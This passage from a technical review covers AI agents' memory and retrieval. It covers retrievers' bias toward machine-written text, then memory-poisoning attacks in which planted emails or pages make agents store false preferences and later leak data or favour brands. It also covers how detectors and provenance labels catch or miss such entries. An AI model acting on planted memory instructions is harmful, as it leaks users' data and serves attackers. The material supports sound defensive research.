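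As in the naming game, chance played a large part in which items survived. Nine runs of a question about the best streamers on the video site Twitch ended with different lists. In the video game example, *Half-Life* appeared in all ten answers at the start and in none by round ten. Items that every answer mentioned at first still dropped out about 7 to 10 per cent of the time.

The models cited their own articles much more often than other pages. In the second round of the replacement test, they cited 38.9 per cent of self-written references, 9.4 per cent of the original references that a detector classified as AI-generated, and 7.4 per cent of the human-written ones. Among references with top marks for relevance, organisation and directness, they cited 38.2 per cent of the self-written pages and 13.3 per cent of the originals. Druck and Smith can't tell whether models favour the style of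 their own articles or the answers in them. They also didn't test whether one model favours articles by another, which matters for groups that mix models.

These simulations added no new human-written pages to the collection, so they probably overstate how fast answers would narrow on the open web. A company's internal database may be closer to the simulated conditions, since it sometimes has only a few documents on a topic and agents may write most of the new ones.

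### Do search engines prefer machine writing?

Some search models appear to rank machine-written text above human text with the same meaning, a tendency researchers call *source bias*. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) credits Dai and colleagues with discovering the bias and attributes it to perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model. Machine-written text tends to have low perplexity, and search models may wrongly score it as more relevant for that reason.

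Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, reproduced the bias in four search models, all trained on MS MARCO, a large set of search questions with passages marked as relevant. They then tested search models that had not yet been trained on such labels. The collections contained scientific abstracts (SciFact) and passages that answer everyday questions (NQ320K), along with a machine-written version of every document.

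In the next table, the bias is the difference between the ranking scores for human and machine text, as a percentage of their average. Positive values favour human text. (The formula printed in the paper would give half these values, but this definition matches the reported numbers.)

| Search model | Training | Bias on SciFact | Bias on NQ320K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | No relevance labels | +19.9 | +17.7 |
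| Contriever | With MS MARCO | −25.5 | −22.6 |
| E5 | No relevance labels | −117.2 | +51.0 |
| E5 | With MS MARCO | −37.7 | −17.2 |

When trained without relevance labels, Contriever ranked human text higher, and E5's preference depended on the collection. After training on MS MARCO, both ranked machine text higher. The Contriever result is clearer evidence, because this training made E5 much worse at finding the right documents on NQ320K. These results contradict the general claim that such search models favour machine text, although models trained in the usual way did show the bias.

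Xion and Nejdl also found that perplexity measured with the search models themselves predicted relevance little better than chance. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) likewise traces the bias to training on relevance labels, which can teach a search model to use surface features of the text as a shortcut.

Changing this training would not necessarily stop the loop. BM25 doesn't learn from labelled examples, yet AI-written pages filled 81 per cent of its top results in the test by Yu and colleagues, who had prompted GPT-5-nano to include distinctive keywords from the original pages. Agents can also dominate a collection just by writing more than people do.

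### How this differs from model collapse

*Model collapse* is a loss of variety, and eventually of quality, in models trained on the output of earlier models. It happens partly because a finite sample can miss rare possibilities. Druck and Smith illustrate this with a die. If ten rolls include no 2, which happens about 16 per cent of the time, and someone reweights the die to match those rolls, it will never produce a 2 again.

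Retrieved text can lose rare answers in a way similar to model collapse, but the search loop changes only the retrieved text $c$ and leaves the weights $\theta$ fixed. Removing the machine-written pages from the collection should therefore restore the earlier range of answers, provided the original pages are still there, whereas a collapsed model would need retraining or replacement. The search loop can also start as soon as an index includes one new page, and it may narrow answers more abruptly because each answer depends on only a few retrieved documents. The same pages could later enter training data and contribute to model collapse.

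### Evidence from live systems

The naming games, transmission chains and search loops described here are simulations, though they use real language models. None of these studies observed a complete loop in a working system. Yu and colleagues call for tests on the live web, and Druck and Smith say they haven't proved that such a collapse is already happening.

The closest measurement from a live system covers the pages that ChatGPT cites. A detector classified 38.9 per cent of them as AI-generated in January 2026 and 42.7 per cent in June, counting pages it labelled as mixed. Most of the questions used asked for comparisons of products, businesses or other named things, and the AI-generated share was higher for these than for other questions. To the extent that the detector is accurate, a live system already reads a lot of machine-written text. But nobody knows which pages came from ChatGPT's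 own earlier answers, and self-written pages were the kind that set off the collapse in the simulations.

To test for this loop directly, researchers could ask a live system the same questions repeatedly over several months and identify which of the pages it cites derive from its earlier answers. If the loop exists, answers should become more alike on questions where such pages accumulate than on similar questions where they don't. The comparison is needed because answers can also converge when people come to agree or the facts become clearer.

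## Deliberate poisoning of memory and retrieval

Most of the harmful entries described so far arose by accident or came from researchers studying how errors spread. An attacker can use the same channel to cause harm deliberately. *Poisoning* means placing content in a memory store, or in a source that an agent will read, to change the agent's later behaviour.

In an ordinary *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in material such as an email, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. The injection normally stops working when the session ends and the program discards the context, but poisoning can affect later sessions. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that misstates where a user wants invoices sent. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but one that stores the false preference could leak every later invoice,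 even after the email has left its context.

Memory poisoning and prompt injection overlap, since an attacker may use an injection to get an entry written to memory. But Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* that poisoning needs only one successful write, whereas an injected instruction has to be in the context every time it takes effect.

### Three stages

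A poisoned entry has an effect only if the agent writes it to the store, a later session retrieves it, and the model then acts on it. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, measure these stages separately. If $W$, $R$ and $A$ stand for writing, retrieval and action, the chance of an effect in a given later session is

$$P(\text{effect}) = P(W)\,P(R \mid W)\,P(A \mid W, R)$$

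We can therefore learn little from a high value for one factor alone. Agent A's note about the slow test passed through the same three stages, although nobody intended any harm.

Over many sessions, even a modest chance per session can add up. Suppose writing succeeds with probability 0.9, and each later session retrieves and acts on the entry with probability 0.3. The chance of at least one effect in $n$ later sessions is

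$$0.9\,(1 - 0.7^n)$$

The chance that a poisoning attempt has succeeded is 27 per cent after one session, 75 per cent after five and about 87 per cent after ten. It cannot exceed 90 per cent, because one attempt in ten fails at the start. The ten sessions could belong to one agent, or to ten agents that share a store and run one session each.

The calculation assumes that nobody deletes the entry and that sessions are independent once it is stored. At the opposite extreme, 30 per cent of stored entries might affect every session and the rest none. The chance of at least one effect would then stay at 27 per cent however many sessions followed. The average number of affected sessions out of ten is 2.7 in both cases, but in the second they are concentrated among a minority of users.

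Real systems can come close to the second case. In one test by Yang and colleagues, agents using a memory system called Letta pursued the attacker's goal on 15.3 per cent of later tasks. These tasks all fell within 16.7 per cent of the runs, which had 7.6 later tasks on average. If the attack had affected each session independently, it would have reached about 72 per cent of runs if all runs were equally long, and at least 40 per cent for any mix of lengths. Letta can keep an entry in a core section of memory that the agent sees in every session, which would explain why the attack tended to work on nearly all of a run's later tasks or on none.

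### What access the attacker needs

The attacker with the most access can write to the store directly. Two early attacks from 2024, PoisonedRAG and AgentPoison, assumed this access to a document collection or an agent's memory. This assumption is strong for a private store but weaker for a wiki that anyone can edit.

MINJA (2025) poisoned an agent's memory through conversation alone, over several turns. The attack can affect other users only if their sessions read from the same memory store as the attacker's.

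The attacker with the least access can control only a web page, email or document that the agent will read during someone else's task. This attacker can't see the store and takes no part in the later session. The three recent studies below all concern this case, so their results are relevant to any agent that reads outside material.

These three studies provide less evidence about shared stores. Dash and colleagues explicitly exclude cases where several users share a store, and the other two studies examine one agent's memory at a time. None of the three measures how many agents a single poisoned entry would reach.

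### MPBench

Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a set of 3,240 test cases in which an agent encounters an attacker's content while doing an ordinary task, such as handling email or files. A judge model then inspects the agent's memory store for the attacker's instruction. If the instruction was saved, the agent gets a related request in a new session, and the judge checks whether the saved entry influenced the response. The researchers tested two agent programs, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running GPT-OSS-120B.

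The reported average attack success rate of 50.46 per cent covers only the first stage and combines two very different agents. The table's last column gives the share of attacks that succeeded in both sessions, calculated by multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the products.

| Agent | Entries written (%) | Written entries that influenced the later session (%) | Both (%) |
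|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 34.25 | 17.40 | 5.3 |
| HERMES | 66.67 | 64.70 | 42.7 |

HERMES was about twice as likely as OpenClaw to store the attacker's content, and about eight times as likely to store and then use it.

Dash and colleagues attribute the difference to memory design. HERMES has a looser rule about what to save and a shorter limit on its history before condensing it into memory. At the start of each session, it also copies its memory into the system prompt, so the agent sees a poisoned entry without looking for it. OpenClaw reads its memory only when the agent calls a search tool. This explanation is plausible, but the programs also differ in other ways, and the researchers did not change one feature at a time.

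The gap in writing was widest for false statements that read like ordinary facts or policies and contain no instruction to remember them. OpenClaw stored 8.33 per cent of these and HERMES 64.50 per cent. (Classifiers built to detect prompt injections also miss many of them, as the next section explains.)

Both agents used the same model, so the results don't show how a stronger model would behave. For email, Slack and web tasks, the agents also received the attacker's content in a block labelled as external, with an instruction to treat it as untrusted. An agent without this warning could be easier to poison.

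### False memories about a user

Pulipaka and colleagues studied *sleeper memory poisoning*, in which a document causes an assistant to store a false memory about its user. The memory has no effect until a later request makes it relevant. They paired documents such as news articles, legal filings and code with 700 attacker goals. 500 of the goals were to change what the assistant says, for example by making it favour a brand, and the other 200 were to change how an agent uses its tools.

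When GPT-5.5 managed its own memory, it stored the false entry in 99.8 per cent of the first group and 91.5 per cent of the second. These rates cover only the writing stage, and the later stages lowered the attack's overall success. The next table shows one attack at all three stages, with 100 tests per row. A separate model chose which memories to retrieve, and the later request was always on a topic related to the entry.

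| Model | Attacker's goal | Written (% of tests) | Retrieved (% of written) | Acted on (% of retrieved) | All three (% of tests) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Change answers | 94.0 | 95.7 | 45.6 | 41.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | Change answers | 100.0 | 95.0 | 61.1 | 58.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Change answers | 72.0 | 87.5 | 82.5 | 52.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Change answers | 92.0 | 96.7 | 83.1 | 73.9 |
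| Kimi K2.6 | Change answers | 99.0 | 94.9 | 73.4 | 69.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | Change actions | 81.0 | 90.1 | 86.3 | 63.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | Change actions | 79.0 | 98.7 | 83.3 | 65.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Change actions | 3.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 3.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Change actions | 65.0 | 96.9 | 95.2 | 60.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Change actions | 83.0 | 97.6 | 81.5 | 66.0 |

In most cases, the entry's relevance to the later request mattered more than the choice of model. When the two were unrelated, the whole attack succeeded in at most 1 per cent of tests that aimed to change answers and 5 per cent of those that aimed to change actions. For attacks on GPT-5.5's answers, the success rate was 58 per cent on related requests and zero on unrelated ones. Pulipaka and colleagues suggest that a false memory is most effective when it resembles useful background that an assistant is supposed to consider, such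 as a dietary need or a preferred supplier.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted the attacks on actions because it rarely stored the poisoned entries. It acted on all three that it did store, though three cases are too few for a reliable rate. In a larger test, the researchers placed poisoned entries directly in each model's memory. When the task was related to the entry, Sonnet acted on 60 per cent of them, the lowest rate of the six models, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest at 89 per cent. Sonnet also refused openly more often than the other models, which usually continued with the user's task when they didn't follow an entry.

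One of the study's main results is a range of 60 to 89 per cent. According to the abstract and the results, this is the rate at which agents act on a poisoned entry once it is in their context. The introduction instead presents it as the rate at which later sessions retrieve poisoned entries.

Malicious entries that are hard to plant in the store can still be dangerous once they are there. Entries meant to make an agent disclose private data were among the harder ones to plant, but every model acted on them more often than on the other kinds of action entry.

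The researchers also tried some attacks by hand on the public web versions of three assistants. ChatGPT with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each stored the intended memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi K2.6 did so in 22. The researchers chose these cases from attacks that had already worked in their tests, so the results show that real products can be vulnerable but don't show how often an attack on them would succeed. They also cover only whether the assistants stored the memory.

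### Five memory systems over many tasks

The first two studies test the effect of an entry in one later session, while Yang and colleagues follow its effect through a long sequence of tasks. Their benchmark, MemoryDojo, has 155 sequences of sessions in office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. In most tests, the attacker's text appears once, in a tool result during the first task. Each later task starts with a fresh context, so the attack can continue only through memory.

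The researchers compared five memory systems, mainly with GPT-5.6-Luna as the agent's model. A-MEM stores linked notes, Graphiti stores a network of relations between people and things, and Mem0 stores extracted facts. Memora links facts to the episodes they came from, and Letta has several levels of memory. The table gives results for 93 sequences in which all tasks came from one area. The researchers adapted the tuned attack to each memory system.

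| Memory system | Written (% of runs) | Retrieved (% of later tasks) | Acted on (% of later tasks) | Acted on at least once (% of runs) | Tuned attack: acted on (% of later tasks) | Tuned attack: at least once (% of runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9 | 89.8 | 21.0 | 45.7 | 44.0 | 71.0 |
| Graphiti | 98.4 | 33.4 | 7.8 | 24.7 | 9.3 | 30.1 |
| Letta | 98.9 | 64.9 | 15.3 | 16.7 | 46.3 | 50.5 |
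| Mem0 | 60.8 | 56.7 | 7.9 | 14.5 | 21.0 | 39.8 |
| Memora | 97.8 | 86.2 | 20.4 | 38.7 | 29.8 | 66.7 |

Four of the systems stored the attacker's content almost every time, but they differed greatly in how often they returned it. Graphiti keeps the full text of an episode, but a search returns only facts about relations. In one inspected banking run, the store held the exact text of the attack, but none of the facts the agent received included it. Mem0 blocked more attacks at the writing stage, possibly because it reduces each session to a few facts.

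A conventional test for prompt injection ends with the session in which the attack arrives, so it can miss most of the harm. With Graphiti, the tuned attack achieved its goal during that session in 4.3 per cent of runs and at least once later in 30.1 per cent.

Poisoned entries also produced new ones, which fits the idea of error reproduction from the section on drift. Depending on the system, 18 to 40 per cent of poisoned retrievals included a copy from a later session under the ordinary attack, and 37 to 63 per cent did under the tuned attack. The program left retrieved memories out of the records it stored, so agents weren't just saving the same text again. But Yang and colleagues did not delete the originals to see whether the copies alone would keep the attack going.

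Planted content can also spread between assistants with private memories. In simulations reported in *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), it spread because users exchanged documents that their assistants had written.

Poisoning was less effective when the memory store already held harmless conversations. Yang and colleagues gave each system about 48 such conversations before a sequence of mixed tasks, then ran the attack. Letta still stored the attacker's content in 96 per cent of runs, but it retrieved that content on only 7.9 per cent of later tasks, compared with 55.7 per cent without the earlier conversations, and never acted on it. With the other four systems, the agent pursued the attacker's goal on 1.5 to 5.3 per cent of later tasks. Many of those tasks were outside the area the attack targeted, which also lowers the rates. Even so, Memora's agent acted on the poisoned content at least once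 in 45 per cent of runs.

Letta was the most vulnerable system by one measure and the most resistant by another, so a company that picked a memory system from a single test could easily choose badly. GPT-5.6-Luna was both agent and judge in the main tests, so any mistakes it makes in recognising an attack could affect the figures.

### Why the rates are not comparable

The three studies use similar names for different quantities. In MPBench, "attack success" means that the agent wrote the entry. In MemoryDojo, which measures writing separately, it means that the agent did what the attacker wanted in the session where the attack arrived. "Retrieval success" in MPBench is the share of written entries that influenced the later response. In MemoryDojo, it is the share of later tasks for which the memory system returned poisoned content, whether or not the agent acted on it. Pulipaka and colleagues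 use "retrieval rate" for the share of written entries that a later session retrieved.

The rates also have different denominators. When MPBench measures influence on the later session, it leaves out attacks that failed at the writing stage. MemoryDojo's share of later tasks includes runs in which nothing reached the store. A rate that counts only entries already in context, like the 60 to 89 per cent above, will usually be higher than either. MPBench also follows each write with one related request, whereas some of MemoryDojo's later tasks barely fit the attacker's goal.

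Even results for the same agent program depend on the set-up. Pulipaka and colleagues describe OpenClaw as keeping all its memories in context, while in the tests by Dash and colleagues, memories entered its context only after a search. MPBench's 50.46 per cent and the sleeper study's 99.8 per cent come from different models, agents, attacks and documents, so they don't show that GPT-5.5 is twice as vulnerable as GPT-OSS-120B.

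### Memory designs that resisted

Pulipaka and colleagues tested a design in which the assistant can't write to its own memory store. A separate model reads the user's request and the assistant's reply, but not the document containing the attacker's content, and decides what to save. The attacker's content can reach the store only if it appears in the reply. GPT-5.5's write rate for the attacker's entries fell from 99.8 to 75.0 per cent for those meant to change answers, and from 91.5 to 46.5 per cent for those meant to change actions.

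The choice of manager mattered too. Given the same conversations, Claude Haiku 4.5 saved the attacker's content in 24.3 per cent of 420 tests and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in 63.8 per cent. The main results came from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the most permissive of five managers, so a stricter one might have lowered those rates considerably. The researchers conclude that the choice of manager mattered more than the choice of assistant, but this holds only if Claude Sonnet 4.6 is left out. Across all six assistants, average write rates ranged from 11 to 57 per cent, a wider range than across the managers.

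How a system retrieves memories affects which tasks a poisoned entry can reach. When a model chose the relevant memories, it returned poisoned entries about actions for 13 to 19 per cent of unrelated requests. An embedding search returned them for 98 or 99 per cent. The search had no minimum score and always returned the five closest memories, even when none was relevant. Pulipaka and colleagues suggest that requests to agents tend to resemble entries about actions, even when the subject differs. For entries meant to change answers, the two methods performed about equally well on unrelated requests. Both methods usually returned the poisoned entry for related requests, so better retrieval can keep poisoned entries out of unrelated tasks but does little to protect related ones.

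Part of Claude Sonnet 4.6's resistance may come from its training. When Pulipaka and colleagues gave the models each other's prompts and memory tools, Sonnet still stored few entries about actions, even with the more permissive setups. GPT-5.5's write rate fell when it used the prompts and tools designed for Claude or Gemini, so a model's apparent vulnerability can come partly from the software around it.

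### Attempts outside the laboratory

Security organisations now list memory poisoning as a separate threat. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation in the United States, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Its entry *AI Agent Context Poisoning* distinguishes between poisoning an agent's memory and poisoning a single conversation thread, where earlier messages remain part of the context. According to the entry *Memory*, memory poisoning can persist into future chat sessions. *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* covers attackers who place documents where an agent's tools will retrieve them.

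OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, lists "Memory & Context Poisoning" among the ten most critical risks for agents, according to *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a summary by the financial-technology foundation FINOS. In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), a co-lead of that entry describes the central problem as an agent carrying untrusted input forward instead of only processing it. These sources define the threat and give defenders a common vocabulary, but they don't report how many attacks have occurred.

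The clearest field evidence comes from Microsoft (2026). Over 60 days, its security researchers examined AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies, written to place a recommendation in an assistant's memory. Most were hidden behind buttons that offered an AI summary of a web page. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in, which combined the summary request with an instruction to remember the recommendation. The companies were ordinary businesses in fields including health, finance and law, and one sold security products. Free tools for adding such buttons to a website were already available.

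This route doesn't fit neatly into the types of access described above because the attacker controls only a link, yet the assistant receives the text as if the user had typed it. A safeguard that trusts the user's own words but not documents could therefore let the text through.

Microsoft observed poisoning attempts but didn't measure their results. The 50 prompts are distinct texts, so the count doesn't measure how many people received or clicked the links. The researchers also didn't count how many assistants stored a recommendation or later gave a different answer because of one. They write that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time. They also write that in several cases they could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported earlier in Microsoft's Copilot (a separate assistant from GitHub Copilot). The article's examples of serious harm, such as a small business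 that collapses after a poisoned assistant recommends cryptocurrency, are hypothetical.

Microsoft's figures show that businesses consider the technique worth trying, and the laboratory studies show that current models can store false memories and act on them. Nobody has yet published a measurement of whether the businesses' recommendations change the answers users receive. To establish harm, an assistant's provider would have to find users whose memories contain one of these recommendations and compare their answers with and without it.

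## Monitoring what is written and retrieved

The current contents of a memory store don't show which tasks an entry has reached or what text it replaced, and often don't show who wrote it. *The Misattribution Gap* (Ahad, Hossain et al., 2026) notes that LangGraph, AutoGen and CrewAI, three common tools for building agents, attach no record of origin to stored documents by default. Anyone who later looks for a harmful entry, whether an attacker planted it or an agent wrote it by mistake, depends on records the program made when entries were written and retrieved.

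### What to record

For each write, the program should record the text, author, source, time and *parent entries*, which are the stored entries that the new one draws on. For each retrieval, it should record the query, the task, and which entries it returned in what order. It should also keep dated copies of the store, since an entry's text today may differ from what an agent read last month. For agent A's note about the slow test, the records might look like this:

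| Field | When A wrote the note | When the program retrieved it for B |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 March, 10:14 | 10 March, 15:40 |
| Agent and task | A, task 301: correct the documentation | B, task 347: change the code |
| Text or query | "This test is slow and may be skipped" | "Tests for this module" |
| Source | A's own conclusion, plus a log showing a 20-minute run | Not applicable |
| Parent entries | None | Not applicable |
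| Entry | Note 112, version 1 | Note 112, version 1, second of five results |

With these records, someone who notices that B skipped the test can trace the note to task 301 and find that A had changed only documentation. They can also search for every other task that received note 112. Daily copies of the store would show that the note first appeared on 3 March and that nobody had edited it by 10 March. The retrieval record shows only that the note was in B's context. Testing whether the note changed B's behaviour requires a replay, which the next section covers.

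Parent entries matter once a model rewrites the note. The merged rule "Skip slow tests for small changes" should list both lessons it came from. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) describes a system that does this automatically by treating the entries it last retrieved as possible parents of the next write. This tends to list too many parents, because an agent may ignore much of what it retrieves. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) also keeps a history of changes to each entry, with times and agent names, so an investigator can isolate everything one agent wrote.

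Such records are of little use if an attacker can edit them. MemLineage signs each entry and adds it to an append-only log, so deleting an entry adds a marker and leaves the original log record in place. According to *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), such formats can reveal that an entry has changed but not whether its content is harmful. Permanent logs also conflict with requests to delete personal data. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial answer, which is that a record of which entries came from which need not keep the deleted text.

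### Checks on the text of an entry

A content classifier is a model that sorts text into categories such as safe and unsafe. It can catch insults, known attack phrases and blunt commands, but a false statement can look just like a true one. Ahad and colleagues found that classifiers missed harmful entries written like ordinary policies or workplace messages, as did Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) in *When Agents Remember Too Much*. Classifiers also miss influence that remains in text scoring below their threshold, which the sub-threshold propagation gap measures. A's note would also pass, since it is polite and the test really is slow.

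Another check compares a new entry with entries the system already trusts. If the store has a colleague's address from the staff directory, the check should flag an email that gives a different address. It can't help when the store has nothing on the subject, as with A's note. It can also block a correction when the trusted entry is out of date. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) describes this drawback in a method that limits the influence of less trusted sources, because the rule that blocks false claims from such a source also blocks true ones.

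A-MemGuard, a published defence, retrieves related memories, compares the reasoning they lead to, and treats disagreement as a warning. When Ahad and colleagues tested it, it caught 7 of 14 harmful entries but also blocked 8 of 10 legitimate regulatory documents. Because it flagged legitimate documents at a higher rate than harmful entries, an alarm in this test was weak evidence that a document was legitimate. With only ten legitimate documents, the true rate of false alarms could be anywhere from about 50 to 94 per cent. Torres and colleagues argue that the method doesn't suit stores of facts, because facts offer no comparable lines of reasoning. The result may therefore be a better guide to how A-MemGuard performs on policy documents than on records of past tasks.

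### Volume and change over time

Counting writes can expose a faulty program or an attack that needs many entries. Suppose an agent writes 40 entries a day on average, with a standard deviation of about six. An alarm set at 60 entries would catch the agent if it got stuck in a loop and wrote hundreds. It would miss a single planted entry, and it might go off on the first day of a new project.

*SuperLocalMemory* tracks an agent's record over a longer period and lowers its trust score as contradictory entries build up. In a test with an agent that wrote normally before adding contradictions, the score fell by 72 per cent. The method helps against a source that misbehaves repeatedly but is slow to react to one bad entry from a source with a good record.

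Dated copies of the store make it possible to list every entry added, changed or deleted since a chosen date. Comparing the text directly can also show that a rule has lost a condition, such as "for documentation changes", which the embedding-distance measure of drift might miss. Comparing an entry with its original source can show that the entry is worded more confidently than the source. Lin and colleagues cite an experiment in which agents' notes sometimes expressed a user's claim more confidently than the user had.

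This kind of comparison, like the drift measure, needs a correct reference. It also misses entries that become wrong without changing, such as a note about a slow test that developers have since made fast. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* points out that current defences typically check an entry when an agent writes it but don't reassess it later.

### Entries that reach many tasks

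Retrieval records can be checked for entries that appear across unusually many kinds of task, which Ahad and colleagues call *retrieval-concentration monitoring*. They tested it on three agents that shared a store, each with its own type of query. One retrieved company policies, one summarised obligations and one wrote reports.

Let $Q$ be the set of query types and $d(q_i, q_j)$ the cosine distance between two of them. The score for entry $m$ is

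$$\mathrm{WRC}(m) = \frac{1}{|Q|(|Q|-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} d(q_i, q_j)\,\mathbf{1}[m \text{ is a result for both } q_i \text{ and } q_j]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition is true and 0 otherwise. An entry that appears for only one type of query scores 0. The score is highest for an entry that appears for several very different queries.

In the test, 18 harmful entries scored between 1.48 and 1.54, and eight harmless documents all scored 0. The AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful entry scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, was therefore 1.0. However, the printed formula can't produce a score of 1.54, because the average cosine distance between three vectors is at most 1.5. The scores would make sense if the researchers added the distances without averaging them, which wouldn't change the AUC.

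Ahad and colleagues argue that an attacker can't easily avoid detection, because an entry that fewer agents retrieve also does less harm. They rewrote harmful entries in 25 ways so that fewer agents would retrieve them. In 11 cases, the entry fell below the detection threshold but stopped working. No version stayed below the threshold and kept its full effect.

But an entry can do harm without reaching every agent. The study's full list includes harmful entries that appeared for only two of the three query types. These would score below the paper's threshold of 1.4848, although a lower threshold would catch them. The paper acknowledges that several narrow entries together could do the same harm as one broad entry. A's note is also narrow, since the program retrieves it only for tasks that involve one test.

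Some harmless entries, such as a style guide or a list of project names, also have a wide reach. In Copilot, where each session starts with the most recent memories for the repository, almost any recent entry would seem to have an unusually wide reach. A monitor for such a system would need to compare each entry with others of the same age and purpose.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a company's agents make 100,000 writes a day, of which ten are harmful, and a detector catches 90 per cent of the harmful writes and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. The detector would raise about 1,009 alarms a day, of which only nine would be real. At two minutes per alarm, a person would need about 34 hours to check one day's alarms.

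In general, if a share $\pi$ of writes is harmful, and the detector flags a share $s$ of harmful writes and a share $f$ of harmless ones, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}$$

In the example, 0.9 per cent of alarms are real. Raising $s$ from 90 to 100 per cent adds only one real alarm a day. Lowering $f$ from 1 to 0.01 per cent cuts false alarms from about 1,000 a day to about ten, so nearly half of all alarms are real.

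Raising an alarm only when two signals agree can lower $f$. If two such detectors made independent errors, the pair would catch about eight of the ten harmful writes and raise about ten false alarms. But real signals are unlikely to be fully independent. For example, a legitimate new policy might contain commands and contradict an older entry, setting off both a classifier and a contradiction check.

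Tests often use a much higher share of harmful entries than a working system would have. *Memory Poisoning Propagation and Repair Mechanism in Multi-Agent Collaborative Environments* (2026), an unreviewed preprint, reports an AUC of 0.94 for a detector that combines the credibility of sources with the consistency of content. In its test data, 5.6 per cent of about 214,000 memory records were poisoned. At that rate, 84 per cent of alarms from the detector in the example would be real. An AUC doesn't depend on how common harmful entries are, so by itself it can't show how many alarms would be false in normal use.

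Small tests also measure false-alarm rates poorly. A method that wrongly flagged 20 per cent of harmless documents would still have about a one-in-six chance of flagging none in a sample of eight. The perfect score for retrieval concentration therefore doesn't show that its false-alarm rate is low enough for a large store. A test with thousands of ordinary documents, run by a different team, would be much more informative.

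False alarms are less disruptive if the system limits what a flagged entry can affect instead of deleting it or sending it to a person. Provenance labels make it possible to apply such limits.

### Labels that last between sessions

With *information-flow control*, the program labels text by origin, copies the label to anything derived from that text, and checks the label before a sensitive action. No one has to judge whether the text is harmful. In the earlier example, an email misstates where a user wants invoices sent. The program stores the false preference with the label "external", and when it retrieves the entry weeks later, it applies the label to the new session too. If the model then tries to send an invoice, code outside the model finds the label and either blocks the action or asks the user. This works even if the model treats the false preference as true.

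The label has to stay with the entry after the first session ends. Ahad and colleagues tested this with documents that looked like company policy but led agents to put customer or patient identifiers in reports, against data-protection rules. They ran 22 such documents on each of five small open models, 110 cases in all. FIDES, an earlier information-flow system, blocked the attack in 108 cases during the session in which the document arrived. But it kept its labels only while a session was running, and in the next session the attack succeeded in 101 cases.

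FIDES left no label in the store in any of the 110 cases. The paper describes the label as lost in only 101 of them; in the other nine, the attack had no effect in either session. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) reports the same weakness in a separate benchmark case. FIDES could not connect a report to information that the agent had stored in an earlier session, but a system that saved its labels with the stored text could.

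Ahad and colleagues then stored a label with each external document and removed certain instructions from labelled documents at retrieval. This blocked 107 of the 110 attacks, or 97.3 per cent. A breakdown of 55 further demonstrations gives a less uniform picture:

| Documents | Model | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Financial | All five | 24 of 24 |
| Health records | Llama-3.1-8B | 7 of 7 |
| Health records | OLMo-2-7B | 6 of 8 |
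| Health records | Mistral-7B | 1 of 8 |
| Health records | gpt-oss-20b | 0 of 8 |

The label survived in all 55 demonstrations, so the failures came from how the system handled it. According to the paper, the two weakest models inferred from earlier outputs in the store that reports should include patient identifiers, even after the program had removed the instruction. Blocking the action itself would avoid this problem because it doesn't require finding and removing the right words.

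*Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) tested that approach on a simulated email assistant. An attacker's email planted an instruction in the assistant's memory. After 100 harmless sessions, the user mentioned a private matter such as their income, and the attack succeeded if the assistant sent the details to the attacker. The researchers used an automated search to improve the emails against each defence. Without a defence, attacks on Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 80 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the type of memory. None succeeded when the program stored labels and blocked all sending in any session that had read labelled text.

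This result supports using stored labels, and it does not depend on Ahad and colleagues' documents. Das and colleagues also prove that the rule blocks this type of attack, as long as the labels follow the untrusted text wherever it goes.

### Labels on rewritten text

That condition is hard to meet because models paraphrase and combine what they read. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) notes that harmful influence can survive rewriting even when none of the original wording remains. Searching new entries for copied phrases is therefore not enough.

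*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* considers false text that reaches the memory store through a trusted tool. The attack always succeeded when the text took on the tool's level of trust and never succeeded when the text kept the label of its original source. These results come from synthetic conditions, and the paper leaves tracking labels through real tools to later work.

The simplest solution is to give everything an agent writes in a session the label of the least trusted thing it has read in that session. *AgentKernel* (2026) describes this as sound but impractical for interactive agents, since reading one external web page would make all of a session's notes untrusted. Labelling each entry by its own sources is more useful, but can miss a source that influenced the entry.

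Ouyang and Hou use weighted links between entries. Let $\ell(p)$ be the label of parent $p$, from 0 for trusted to 3 for external, and let $w(p,c)$ estimate how much $p$ influenced the new entry $c$. With a threshold $\tau$, the new label is

$$\ell(c) = \max_{p\,:\,w(p,c) > \tau} \ell(p)$$

A new entry is therefore no more trusted than the least trusted parent that clearly influenced it. If no parent's influence exceeds the threshold, the system treats the entry as trusted by default, but operators can change this.

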